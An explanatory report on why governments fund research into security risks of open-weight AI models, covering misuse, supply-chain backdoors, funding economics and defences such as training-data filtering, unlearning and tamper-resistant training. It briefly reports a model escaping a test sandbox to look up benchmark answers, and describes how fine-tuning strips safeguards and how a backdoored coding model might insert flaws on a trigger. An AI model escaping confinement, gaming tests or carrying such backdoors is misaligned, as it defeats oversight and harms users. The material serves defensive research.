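# Government funding of research into the security risks of open-source AI models

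## What security risks do open-source AI models pose?

An open-source AI model is one that anyone can download, run, modify and share. Researchers, companies and hobbyists widely use such models for their cost, privacy and control. Openness also makes some security risks harder to manage, because the developer permanently loses control of a model once it is released. Governments have begun to fund research into these risks, including the risk that people will misuse open models against others and the risk that a downloaded model will harm whoever installs it.

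### Weights, fine-tuning and kinds of openness

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, software adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful text, code or images. The largest open models have close to three trillion weights. Anyone who has the file of weights and hardware with enough memory to hold it can run the model without asking the developer.

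People who download an open-source model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that it writes in the house style. Someone could use the same procedure to stop the model from refusing dangerous questions, by training it on answers to them.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, either an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests, so the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw access. Strictly, an "open source" model must also come with its code and information about its training data, and few releases meet that standard. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, covers sixteen notable open releases, none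 of which includes the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that publishes the definition. Exceptions include a Swiss public consortium's release of weights, data and training code together.

In policy writing, "open source" often means only "open-weight", and "open model" can cover both when the difference doesn't matter. The difference matters for security in one respect, because someone with only the weights can test and alter a model but cannot inspect its training data.

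### Two kinds of risk

Misuse risk is the risk that someone removes a model's safeguards and uses it to harm other people. These safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Tampering means modifying a downloaded model to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities. This currently takes little effort. A few dozen training examples and a few minutes can undo fine-tuning meant to resist tampering, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the British government.

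People already tamper with open models routinely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to thousands of open text models that users have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. The clearest evidence of actual harm is that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

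Open models can get much better at hacking within months. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled an open model called Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a stronger version, K3.1 Pro, in October. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing K3.1 Pro. A version trained without those cuts solved 90.5%, so the cuts lowered the score by nine or ten points, far less than the rest of the extra training raised it.

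Supply-chain risk is the risk that a model harms its own user. A model reaches that user through a supply chain of datasets, code, base models, modified copies and repositories, and an attacker can interfere at any of these points. The attacker might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound software for months, then insert a security hole whenever a request mentions a certain company. The downloaded file might also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when the user opens it. Other flaws arise without anyone planting them. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a sandbox meant to isolate it during testing and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Similar behaviour on a company's network could do real damage.

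Open models tend to pass through many hands, often in several countries. Casper and colleagues argue that this gives any single participant more chances to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to say who is accountable. Hugging Face, the main public repository, holds more than 3 million public models, and developers have built over 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer report, attributes 99.2% of downloads to 1.5% of the model repositories. This concentration means that inspectors could cover most of what people use by checking relatively few files, but also that a flaw in one popular base model could spread to thousands of products.

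Misuse and compromised models call for different defences. A safeguard against misuse has to withstand an adversary who runs the model, with full access to it and plenty of time. The user of a compromised model is the victim, and will willingly scan a file, install a fix or switch to a clean copy if warned. The two risks can overlap, because even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safeguards. A firm that adapts a model for customer service may unknowingly offer the public a model that helps with requests it used to refuse.

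Users also get around closed models' refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and researchers have broken these models' safeguards through fine-tuning services that some developers sell. But developers of open models have far fewer ways to respond when safeguards fail.

### Why the usual protections stop working

Most of a closed model's safeguards run on the developer's servers, outside the model itself, so they don't apply to copies that other people run from published weights.

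| Protection | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | The developer sees requests and can look for patterns of abuse | The model runs on other people's machines, out of the developer's sight |
| Content filters | Separate software checks requests and answers and blocks harmful ones | The user can switch the filter off |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer can ask who its customers are and cut them off | Running a downloaded copy requires no account |
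| Recall | The developer can patch the model, go back to an earlier version or withdraw it | Existing copies keep working |

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the last row. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI could have taken down its own download page but could not have withdrawn the copies users already had. Users were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

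Some protections still work after a model's weights are released. UK AISI notes that filters shipped with an open model guard against accidents and misuse by unsophisticated users, that halting downloads slows the model's spread, and that offering a safer replacement can make a bad model obsolete sooner. A developer can also delay the release. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, so it had twelve days in which it could watch how people used the model and still decide against publishing the weights.

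Hardware is also a barrier, but only a partial one. Few individuals can run a model with three trillion parameters, but Mozilla found that the best model that can run on a single server scored only ten points below the top score on a widely used capability index. The best model for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. A criminal group that can rent a server can therefore run a model fairly close to the best.

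### What openness is good for

Research on AI safety depends heavily on open models. Outside researchers can probe a closed model only by sending it requests, but if they have the weights they can look inside the model, retrain it and let colleagues repeat the experiment on an identical copy. Casper and colleagues cite the 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, which let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. UK AISI calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research" and credits them with wider testing for weaknesses and greater transparency. Its opinion carries more weight because its job is to look for danger. The research that governments are funding also needs this kind of access, since researchers can't measure how well a model resists tampering unless they can tamper with it.

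Privacy is a more everyday reason, since an organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient files, legal papers or source code to another company. Amazon (2026), which released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December, says customers asked for this kind of control. The Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, adds the ability to audit a model and choose how to deploy it. Security teams also benefit. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO* that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate a breach of its own systems.

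Open models can be considerably cheaper than closed ones, but the savings vary. Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 lists at $4.40 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $50 for Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, and GLM-5.2 came out ahead in one test of web-page design. The difference is smaller at the top of the range, where *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) put that model's price at half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and level with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Users who host a model themselves must also pay for hardware, and the cost of computing and infrastructure was the most common complaint in Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers.

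If every capable model were closed, a handful of companies would decide who may use AI, for what purposes and at what price. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. East African farmers diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness and naturally picks appealing cases, but it is hard to see a closed service replacing either model. Open weights also reduce dependence on a single supplier. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. As Krywko (2026) explained in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, publishing the weights would let other organisations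 host the model themselves.

### Where open models stand in late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open model at the start of December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models trailed closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that compares models across years. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached 337 about 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

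Other estimates of the lag are similar. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Hugging Face's autumn report gives two to five months. For hacking ability, UK AISI estimated four to seven months in July, a figure cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Hedlin also says the gap is narrowing, but this is less certain, because the lags Raschka calculated rise and fall without much of a trend. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64.

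Published benchmarks may also make open models look closer to closed models than they are. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Amazon scored K3.1 Pro at 77.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of its training data, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and K3.1 Pro 58.6. Amazon has an interest in a test that puts Ergo ahead of K3.1 Pro, but it also published results on scientific computing tasks where Ergo scored 21.3, compared with 35.7 for K3.1 Pro and 67.9 for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. The laboratories also hold private models that none of these comparisons include. An ability that appears in a public closed model will probably be available for anyone to download roughly three to six months later, and somewhat later in the fields where open models are weakest.

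Most of the leading open models are Chinese. They include Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in August. American companies such as Amazon, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab also release large open models. But 华尔街见闻 reported that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. A government studying the models its citizens use will often be studying foreign ones, whose developers it cannot easily question or regulate.

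### What "targeted research" means

In ordinary research funding, an agency invites proposals across a broad field, applicants choose their own questions, and reviewers pick the applications they think best. In targeted research, the funder names the problem first. For example, one of the sixteen open problems that Casper and colleagues set out is how well removing hazardous training data works for different categories of harm. Removing it has reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but nobody yet knows how far it can limit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. A funder could publish that question as a call for proposals almost as it stands. A programme can also target AI security without targeting open models, so the purpose of each sum matters as much as its size. Named funding is expressly for research on the security of open models, eligible funding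 can be spent on such research if researchers choose, and related funding goes to AI security in general.

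## Why should governments pay for this research rather than leave it to developers?

The main argument for public funding is that a good defence for open models is worth more to society than to any company that might pay for it. A developer that invents a way to make models harder to tamper with bears the whole cost, but rivals can copy the method once it is published, and most of the people it protects will never buy anything from the developer. Companies therefore tend to do less of this research than would be worthwhile for society.

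### Why companies spend too little

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and its provider cannot easily stop anyone from using it. A published method for making models resist tampering fits this description, because ten developers can use it as easily as one and the inventor cannot easily charge them. The inventor could keep it secret, but then it would protect only one company's models and outsiders could not check whether it worked.

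Useful research can go unfunded when developers can benefit from it without paying. Suppose a method would cost £5 million to develop and would be worth £1 million to each of ten developers. The total benefit would be £10 million, but a developer that paid for the work alone would lose £4 million. If all ten split the bill, each would pay £500,000 and come out ahead. But each would gain more by letting the other nine pay, since their shares would rise only to about £556,000 and they would still profit. If enough developers reason this way, nobody pays. A government that spent the £5 million would produce a net gain of £5 million, less the cost of raising the money and running the programme.

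How much research a grant adds depends on how widely the benefit is spread. If one large developer valued the method at £6 million, it would have reason to pay for the work itself, and a grant would mostly fund research that would have happened anyway.

So far the example counts only developers, but most victims of misuse are neither developers nor their customers. If the same method also spared the public £20 million of harm, it would be worth developing even at a cost of £12 million, which is more than all ten developers together would pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a real example in AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer harm that the developer does not. Companies also have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace, as harms from modified open models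 often are. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

Compromised models are a partial exception, because the user is the victim and may pay for protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Guardian, a scanning platform sold by the security company Protect AI, has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of open-source models through its integration with Hugging Face. The case for public money is weaker for tools like this than for research on misuse. A company can sell a scanner by subscription, but rivals can copy a published finding about how backdoors work, so the case is stronger for the basic research behind such tools.

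### Evidence of underinvestment

There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers underinvest in safety. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and inferred a likely shortfall from economic theory and research on other industries.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The supplier first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers. More safety training lowers the cost of accidents, but each extra example helps less than the one before. The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit,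 because lower accident costs give each an edge over its rivals. The supplier may spend too little, because its work benefits every firm and bargaining lets it collect only part of the gain.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. It also assumes that the supplier charges for access. An open-weight developer collects no fee from people who run downloaded copies, so its share of the gain is probably smaller still.

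*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that competition works against safety for rarer and more serious accidents. Companies fix frequent failures, such as chatbots that make up facts, because these put customers off. They have no such incentive to work on rare catastrophes, and the exploratory research this requires has high upfront costs and produces results that others can use. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which suggests that respondents considered catastrophic risks more neglected. The survey did not measure actual spending on safety research.

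Developers' own documentation also suggests that they do too little of this research. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that released models in 2025. Six organisations described some effort to make the training data safer. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after tampering, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Developers may have done work they did not describe, or may have judged the methods too immature to use. Casper and colleagues nonetheless consider companies' incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models "currently limited". The economic argument implies that companies will do too little research, but they still have some incentive to develop safeguards, as Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro's training data shows.

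### How advocates have made the case in Washington

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, made an early official version of the argument in July 2024. President Biden had asked for advice on whether to restrict open models. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that future evidence might. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and support outside research on reducing them, through grants or access to computing power. The proposed research was expressly about open weights and was part of a plan to keep models open while finding out how dangerous they were.

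DeepSeek's releases that winter made the subject more urgent. At a House subcommittee hearing on the company in April 2025, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, argued that AI models had become far more capable without equal progress in robustness or security, because companies were more focused on commercial applications (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). He worried that American organisations would build on Chinese models containing backdoors that nobody had a good way to detect. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research, already had a programme on open-source security, and Fist asked Congress to expand such programmes to cover problems specific to open-source AI.

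Fist also argued that more reliable models would help American companies win customers abroad. This is a weaker reason for public funding, because a company that can win customers through reliability already has a motive to pay for the research.

Later that month, the government asked in the Federal Register (2025) for ideas for a new research plan focused on its "unique role" in AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied with proposals described in *R Street urges federal research strategy with focus on open-source AI*. It wanted research comparing the weaknesses of open and closed systems, including tampering with models in public repositories, and work on automated tools for checking models and datasets. R Street also argued that private innovation is unlikely to be enough, though it made that claim explicitly only about AI agents, which act with some independence and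 whose risks often have no clear owner. The same reasoning could apply to open models that many parties have modified or redistributed.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, replied to the same notice. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) put private American investment in AI of all kinds at $109.1 billion in 2024, but argued that some research would still be underfunded. It urged the government to fund work that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or publish. Publication matters because other developers cannot use a solution that one company keeps secret.

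In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) argued that companies will fix failures that directly cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service, but are less likely to pay for expensive basic research with little immediate return or to deal with accidents for which no one is clearly liable. Kraprayoon proposed a fellowship and small-grants scheme costing about $40 million a year. The scheme would have funded related research rather than work specifically on open models, because the memo's priorities were unexpected model behaviour, secure hardware and AI agents.

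Some arguments about "AI security" don't apply to open models. For example, the Institute for Progress (2025) described a "clear market failure" in which competing companies spend too little on protecting their technology from foreign hackers, but protecting weights from theft is pointless once the developer has published them.

Some advocates of public funding also stand to gain from it. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) asked the government to fund research on sharing models securely and argued that academics pursue ideas that industry would not. That may be true, but universities would receive much of the money.

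### Objections to public funding

The economic argument shows only that someone has to organise payment for the research, so rich developers could still be made to pay. In the invented example, a government could charge each of the ten developers £500,000 and fund the work without using general taxation. Trout suggests requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic accidents. Insurers would then have a reason to fund safety research, perhaps through a single body that would capture most of the benefit. Trout still calls public grants "essential" for exploratory work.

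Charging developers is harder when their models are open, because many of the leading open-model developers are in China and the people who modify their models may be anonymous. Regulation also has drawbacks. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. Some supporters of public research want to ask less of developers. Stanford HAI calls rigid liability rules impractical for open developers, and Haiman Wong, in R Street Institute's *R Street suggests path for 'navigating' open-source AI debate*, proposes shielding lower-risk open projects from liability. A government that takes this advice removes one of the developers' reasons to pay, and should expect to pay more itself. It would be sensible for developers to pay to protect and test their own models, and for governments to fund methods that anyone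 can use.

Companies already cooperate to some extent through bodies such as the Open Secure AI Alliance, and they sometimes supply public goods without a subsidy. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, for example, have released free companion models that screen requests or answers. But such filters do little against deliberate misuse, since users can switch them off. Several leading developers have also voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence of how well these work in the long term. A funder should still check what companies are already doing before paying for the same work.

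Public money may also help foreign competitors. A British grant could produce a method that Moonshot or Alibaba adopts for free. For research on misuse, this would usually be a success, because people in Britain are safer if a model that anyone can download is harder to abuse, wherever its developer is based. Fist suggested prizes that only American developers could win, on condition that they publish their results. The money would stay in the United States, but foreign developers could still use the research. A more serious problem is that governments can free-ride too. If the ten developers in the example were ten countries, each would have the same reason to wait for the others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) looks for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health, where countries have faced similar problems.

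Safeguards may also make risky releases look safe. A developer might advertise a publicly funded defence and publish a model that it would otherwise have held back. Casper and colleagues warn researchers about "safety washing", or presenting work as making AI safer when it does little to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that some models might enable acute misuse if released with open weights, even with safeguards. Funders can reduce the danger of false reassurance by paying independent teams to attack each defence and by publishing the failures, which may also persuade a developer not to release a model. But a government cannot stop companies from quoting only the good results.

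Finally, agencies may not know enough to choose good projects. NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and warned that a badly run monitoring effort could waste public money without reducing the risks much. Fist told Congress that DeepSeek had caught the US government off guard because it lacked technical staff, and noted that the median federal scientist or engineer was over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project. Age is a poor measure of expertise, but few officials have worked on the most advanced models. Kraprayoon proposed bringing in researchers for fixed terms to run small, fast grants. Governments can also hire specialists permanently. Four UK AISI researchers helped write Casper and colleagues' list of open problems, so at least one government has people who can judge this work.

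### How much to spend, and on what

The public-good argument gives a reason to expect too little research, but it doesn't show how much governments should spend. The invented example has a clear answer only because its figures are certain. If the £5 million method had a one-in-ten chance of working, the expected return would be £3 million, counting the £10 million benefit to developers and the £20 million benefit to the public, and the government should not pay for it. With a one-in-four chance, the expected return would be £7.5 million, and the government should pay. Funders of real proposals have to estimate both the chance of success and the harm prevented, and they have little data on either.

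Many other kinds of research are public goods too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, replied to the same federal notice with *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ITIF wanted "unlocking AI" to be the guiding goal of federal research and gave priority to work linking the design of AI systems to their performance. CNAS's own list included biotechnology and computing power for universities. Borges argues in *Innovation Lightbulb* that private capital alone cannot deliver the safeguards the United States needs, but also notes that federal research budgets are shrinking. Kraprayoon suggested that agencies could start by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance, but whether that would be an improvement depends on which research would lose the money.

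## Can safeguards be made to survive modification?

Researchers can make some safeguards harder to remove, but nobody has shown that one can withstand a determined person who has the model's weights. Defences added to a finished model have mostly failed when other researchers attacked them for longer or in new ways. The most durable method so far is to filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In the small models tested to date, however, someone with suitable data could still undo the effect of filtering for less than $100 of computing.

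### The research agenda

The main list of unsolved problems, by Casper and colleagues, appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026. Its 16 problems fall into five groups, ordered from a model's training data to its spread after release. The list leaves out tools that users can switch off, such as content filters, and methods that work much the same way for closed models.

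| Group | Problems | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Can a model learn dangerous skills from harmless documents that a filter let through? |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | 3 | How can a developer stop a model from using harmful information that it finds online? |
| Tampering tests | 4 | Which modifications must testers try in order to estimate the worst case? |
| Staged release | 3 | If a developer keeps part of a model on its own servers, how easily can an attacker reconstruct the missing part? |
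| Tracing models | 3 | Can an identifying mark in the weights survive compression, fine-tuning and merging with other models? |

Staged release gives the developer more time, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and investigators could use tracing to learn which model someone has altered and how far it has spread, but neither makes a model harder to modify.

Casper and colleagues do not expect a perfect safeguard, because people can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive, so a funder needs to know how much effort an attacker would need to undo a defence, not just that it "works".

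Researchers on the UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team rated the methods in an overview and described the ratings as best guesses. The institute named curating training data and full-access audits among the most important methods. Curating training data reduces the risk of releasing a model. In full-access audits, testers modify the model themselves to find out the worst it could do.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* also lists misuse of open models among the objectives for research on safeguards, and the work on it includes finding out "whether feasible solutions exist". The institute's post *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* names such misuse as one of three key challenges for safeguards, alongside preventing misuse of models that companies host and stopping outsiders from corrupting a model through its data, instructions or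 weights. The post also mentions the institute's Challenge Fund, which offers academics and nonprofits grants for AI safety and security research, not just for work on open models.

### How training-data filtering works

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, when it processes a huge amount of text. Later fine-tuning can teach it to refuse dangerous questions, but usually leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a little more fine-tuning can bring the answers back. If the dangerous material was never in the training data, an attacker has to teach it to the model.

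O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biology that might help someone make a weapon. The project brought together the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. Its full filter worked in four steps:

1. The researchers took 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, and had a language model draw up a list of key terms from them.
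2. A simple program searched every document in the training data for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks.
3. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each one was to be hazardous. The researchers removed those that scored above a set threshold.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained, repeating some of the text to keep the total amount of training the same.

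The keyword search reduces the computing needed, because the classifier checks only about one document in twelve. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

The four filtering steps are hard to do well. A filter cautious enough to keep out hazardous material also throws away a lot of harmless biology. Text on the web comes in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. Casper and colleagues add that a developer may not discover a mistake until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

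Filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents keeps more of the useful text, because a model can still learn from the harmless parts of a page. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They acknowledge that filters struggle with information that has both good and bad uses, but consider filtering safer than relying on the defences now available for finished models.

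### The strongest evidence for filtering

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they used a strong filter that removed every document flagged by a keyword search, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that concentrated on higher-quality text. A weaker filter used the same keyword search in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where the filter removed 5% of the documents.

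The researchers measured the results with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. A model could score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model could not compare the options.

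On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of ability in other subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back to the models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, across 10,000 steps, each one a round of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining throughout.

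The researchers compared filtering with a defence called circuit breaking, which they added to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. They also tested a version with extra training against simulated attacks. Before tampering, these defences worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. Under harmful fine-tuning, filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

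Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, while the filtered models' scores did not change. An organisation that adapts a filtered model for a harmless purpose, such as a hospital fine-tuning it on discharge letters, would therefore be unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information that someone supplied. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. Filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking made models much worse at it, so the two defences complemented each other. But no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text. This weakness may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right passage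 may not need a model to read it. It would matter more if the model could find and combine many passages that a novice would not understand.

The researchers also tried having a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information, hoping that a model trained on the altered text would learn the wrong facts. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it sometimes raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

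These results come from small models that had not been trained to hold a conversation or follow instructions. To save computing power, the researchers stopped training once their unfiltered model could answer half of the original benchmark questions. The largest open models are roughly 400 times as large, and the study cannot show whether filtering would work as well on them.

### What it costs to reverse a filter

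Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is less of an obstacle than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the attacks in the earlier study would cost about $50 in computing time.

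That estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining one could be the main difficulty. The biology questions and documents they used came from a larger collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous information should also be harder to gather than a harmless substitute. But nobody yet knows how good the data would need to be.

Maiwald and colleagues, many of whom work at UK AISI, studied a case in which the data is easy to find. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text, and biologists use them to predict things such as how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models openly, and some leave viral sequences out of the training data because the models might otherwise help someone design a dangerous virus.

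The researchers trained models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering out viral proteins mainly weakened predictions about viruses, and the effect grew with model size. Moving from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions about viral mutations only 36% as much with filtered data as with unfiltered data. For non-viral proteins, the figure was 99%.

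Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, then restored almost all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost only $47–79 in computing. The 3-billion-parameter model needed at least three times as much computing as the 650-million-parameter one, so reversing a filter might become expensive for much larger models. For now, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that it may be necessary to control access to the models or to the hazardous data, though only access to the data can be controlled once a model is open.

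There is also some doubt about why filtered models resist tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models after some of their internal weights were rescaled in a way that left their answers unchanged. After 293 training steps, a filtered model reached 59% accuracy on its new training material without the rescaling and 69% with it, about the same as the unfiltered model. Part of the filtered model's resistance may therefore have come from how its weights were scaled rather than from missing knowledge. The finding applies only to those runs and that amount of training, but it is a reason to test filtered models directly instead of assuming that filtering their training data made them safe.

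### Where filtering works and where it does not

The evidence for filtering is strongest for whole technical fields, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. A model needs precise facts to be useful in such a field, and only a small share of documents contain them. Casper and colleagues judge that removing an entire scientific or engineering domain can produce a durable safeguard, but that removing a narrow scientific topic has worked less well.

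Filtering training data does not reliably change behaviours such as refusing harmful requests or producing abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and earlier studies had found that such models were sometimes easier to trick with cleverly worded prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that abusive language requires no specialist knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove. A model may also need to have seen harmful text to recognise and reject it.

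Skills that attackers and defenders share, such as finding flaws in software, are even harder to remove. Moonshot's filtering had a small effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that a developer would have to remove much more to make a large difference, and would probably make the model worse at programming.

Results also depend on how the developer filters the data. OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, according to Casper and colleagues, while other teams had used filtering to reduce knowledge of dangerous biology. These differences are hard to explain because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it. A public funder could help by requiring grant-holders to report both.

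### Defences added after training

Filtering cannot help with a model that has already been trained, and retraining a large one from scratch is expensive. Many researchers have therefore tried to protect trained models, either by erasing knowledge or by making the weights resist later changes.

Unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model forget a chosen subject. In one common method, developers fine-tune the model to push its internal activity towards random noise on hazardous documents while keeping it as close to unchanged as possible on harmless ones. The model then answers hazardous questions badly, but the knowledge often remains recoverable. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers brought it back through hostile fine-tuning, through harmless fine-tuning on unrelated subjects, and by rephrasing the question.

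Tamper-resistant training is meant to prepare a model for attempts to remove its safeguards. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen such defences and found two broad strategies. Anchoring aims to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the model learn harmful behaviour but is designed to make it lose its general abilities in the process, so that it is useless to the attacker.

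Several of these defences simulate an attack while the developer is still training the model. In simplified form, the developer minimises a total penalty:

*total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty after a simulated attack*

The ordinary penalty is high if the model behaves unsafely or does useful tasks badly. To calculate the other part, the developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy briefly on harmful examples and measures how it behaves. This part is high if the copy has become harmful, for an anchoring defence, or if it is still useful, for self-destruction. The number λ sets the weight of resistance to the attack relative to ordinary behaviour.

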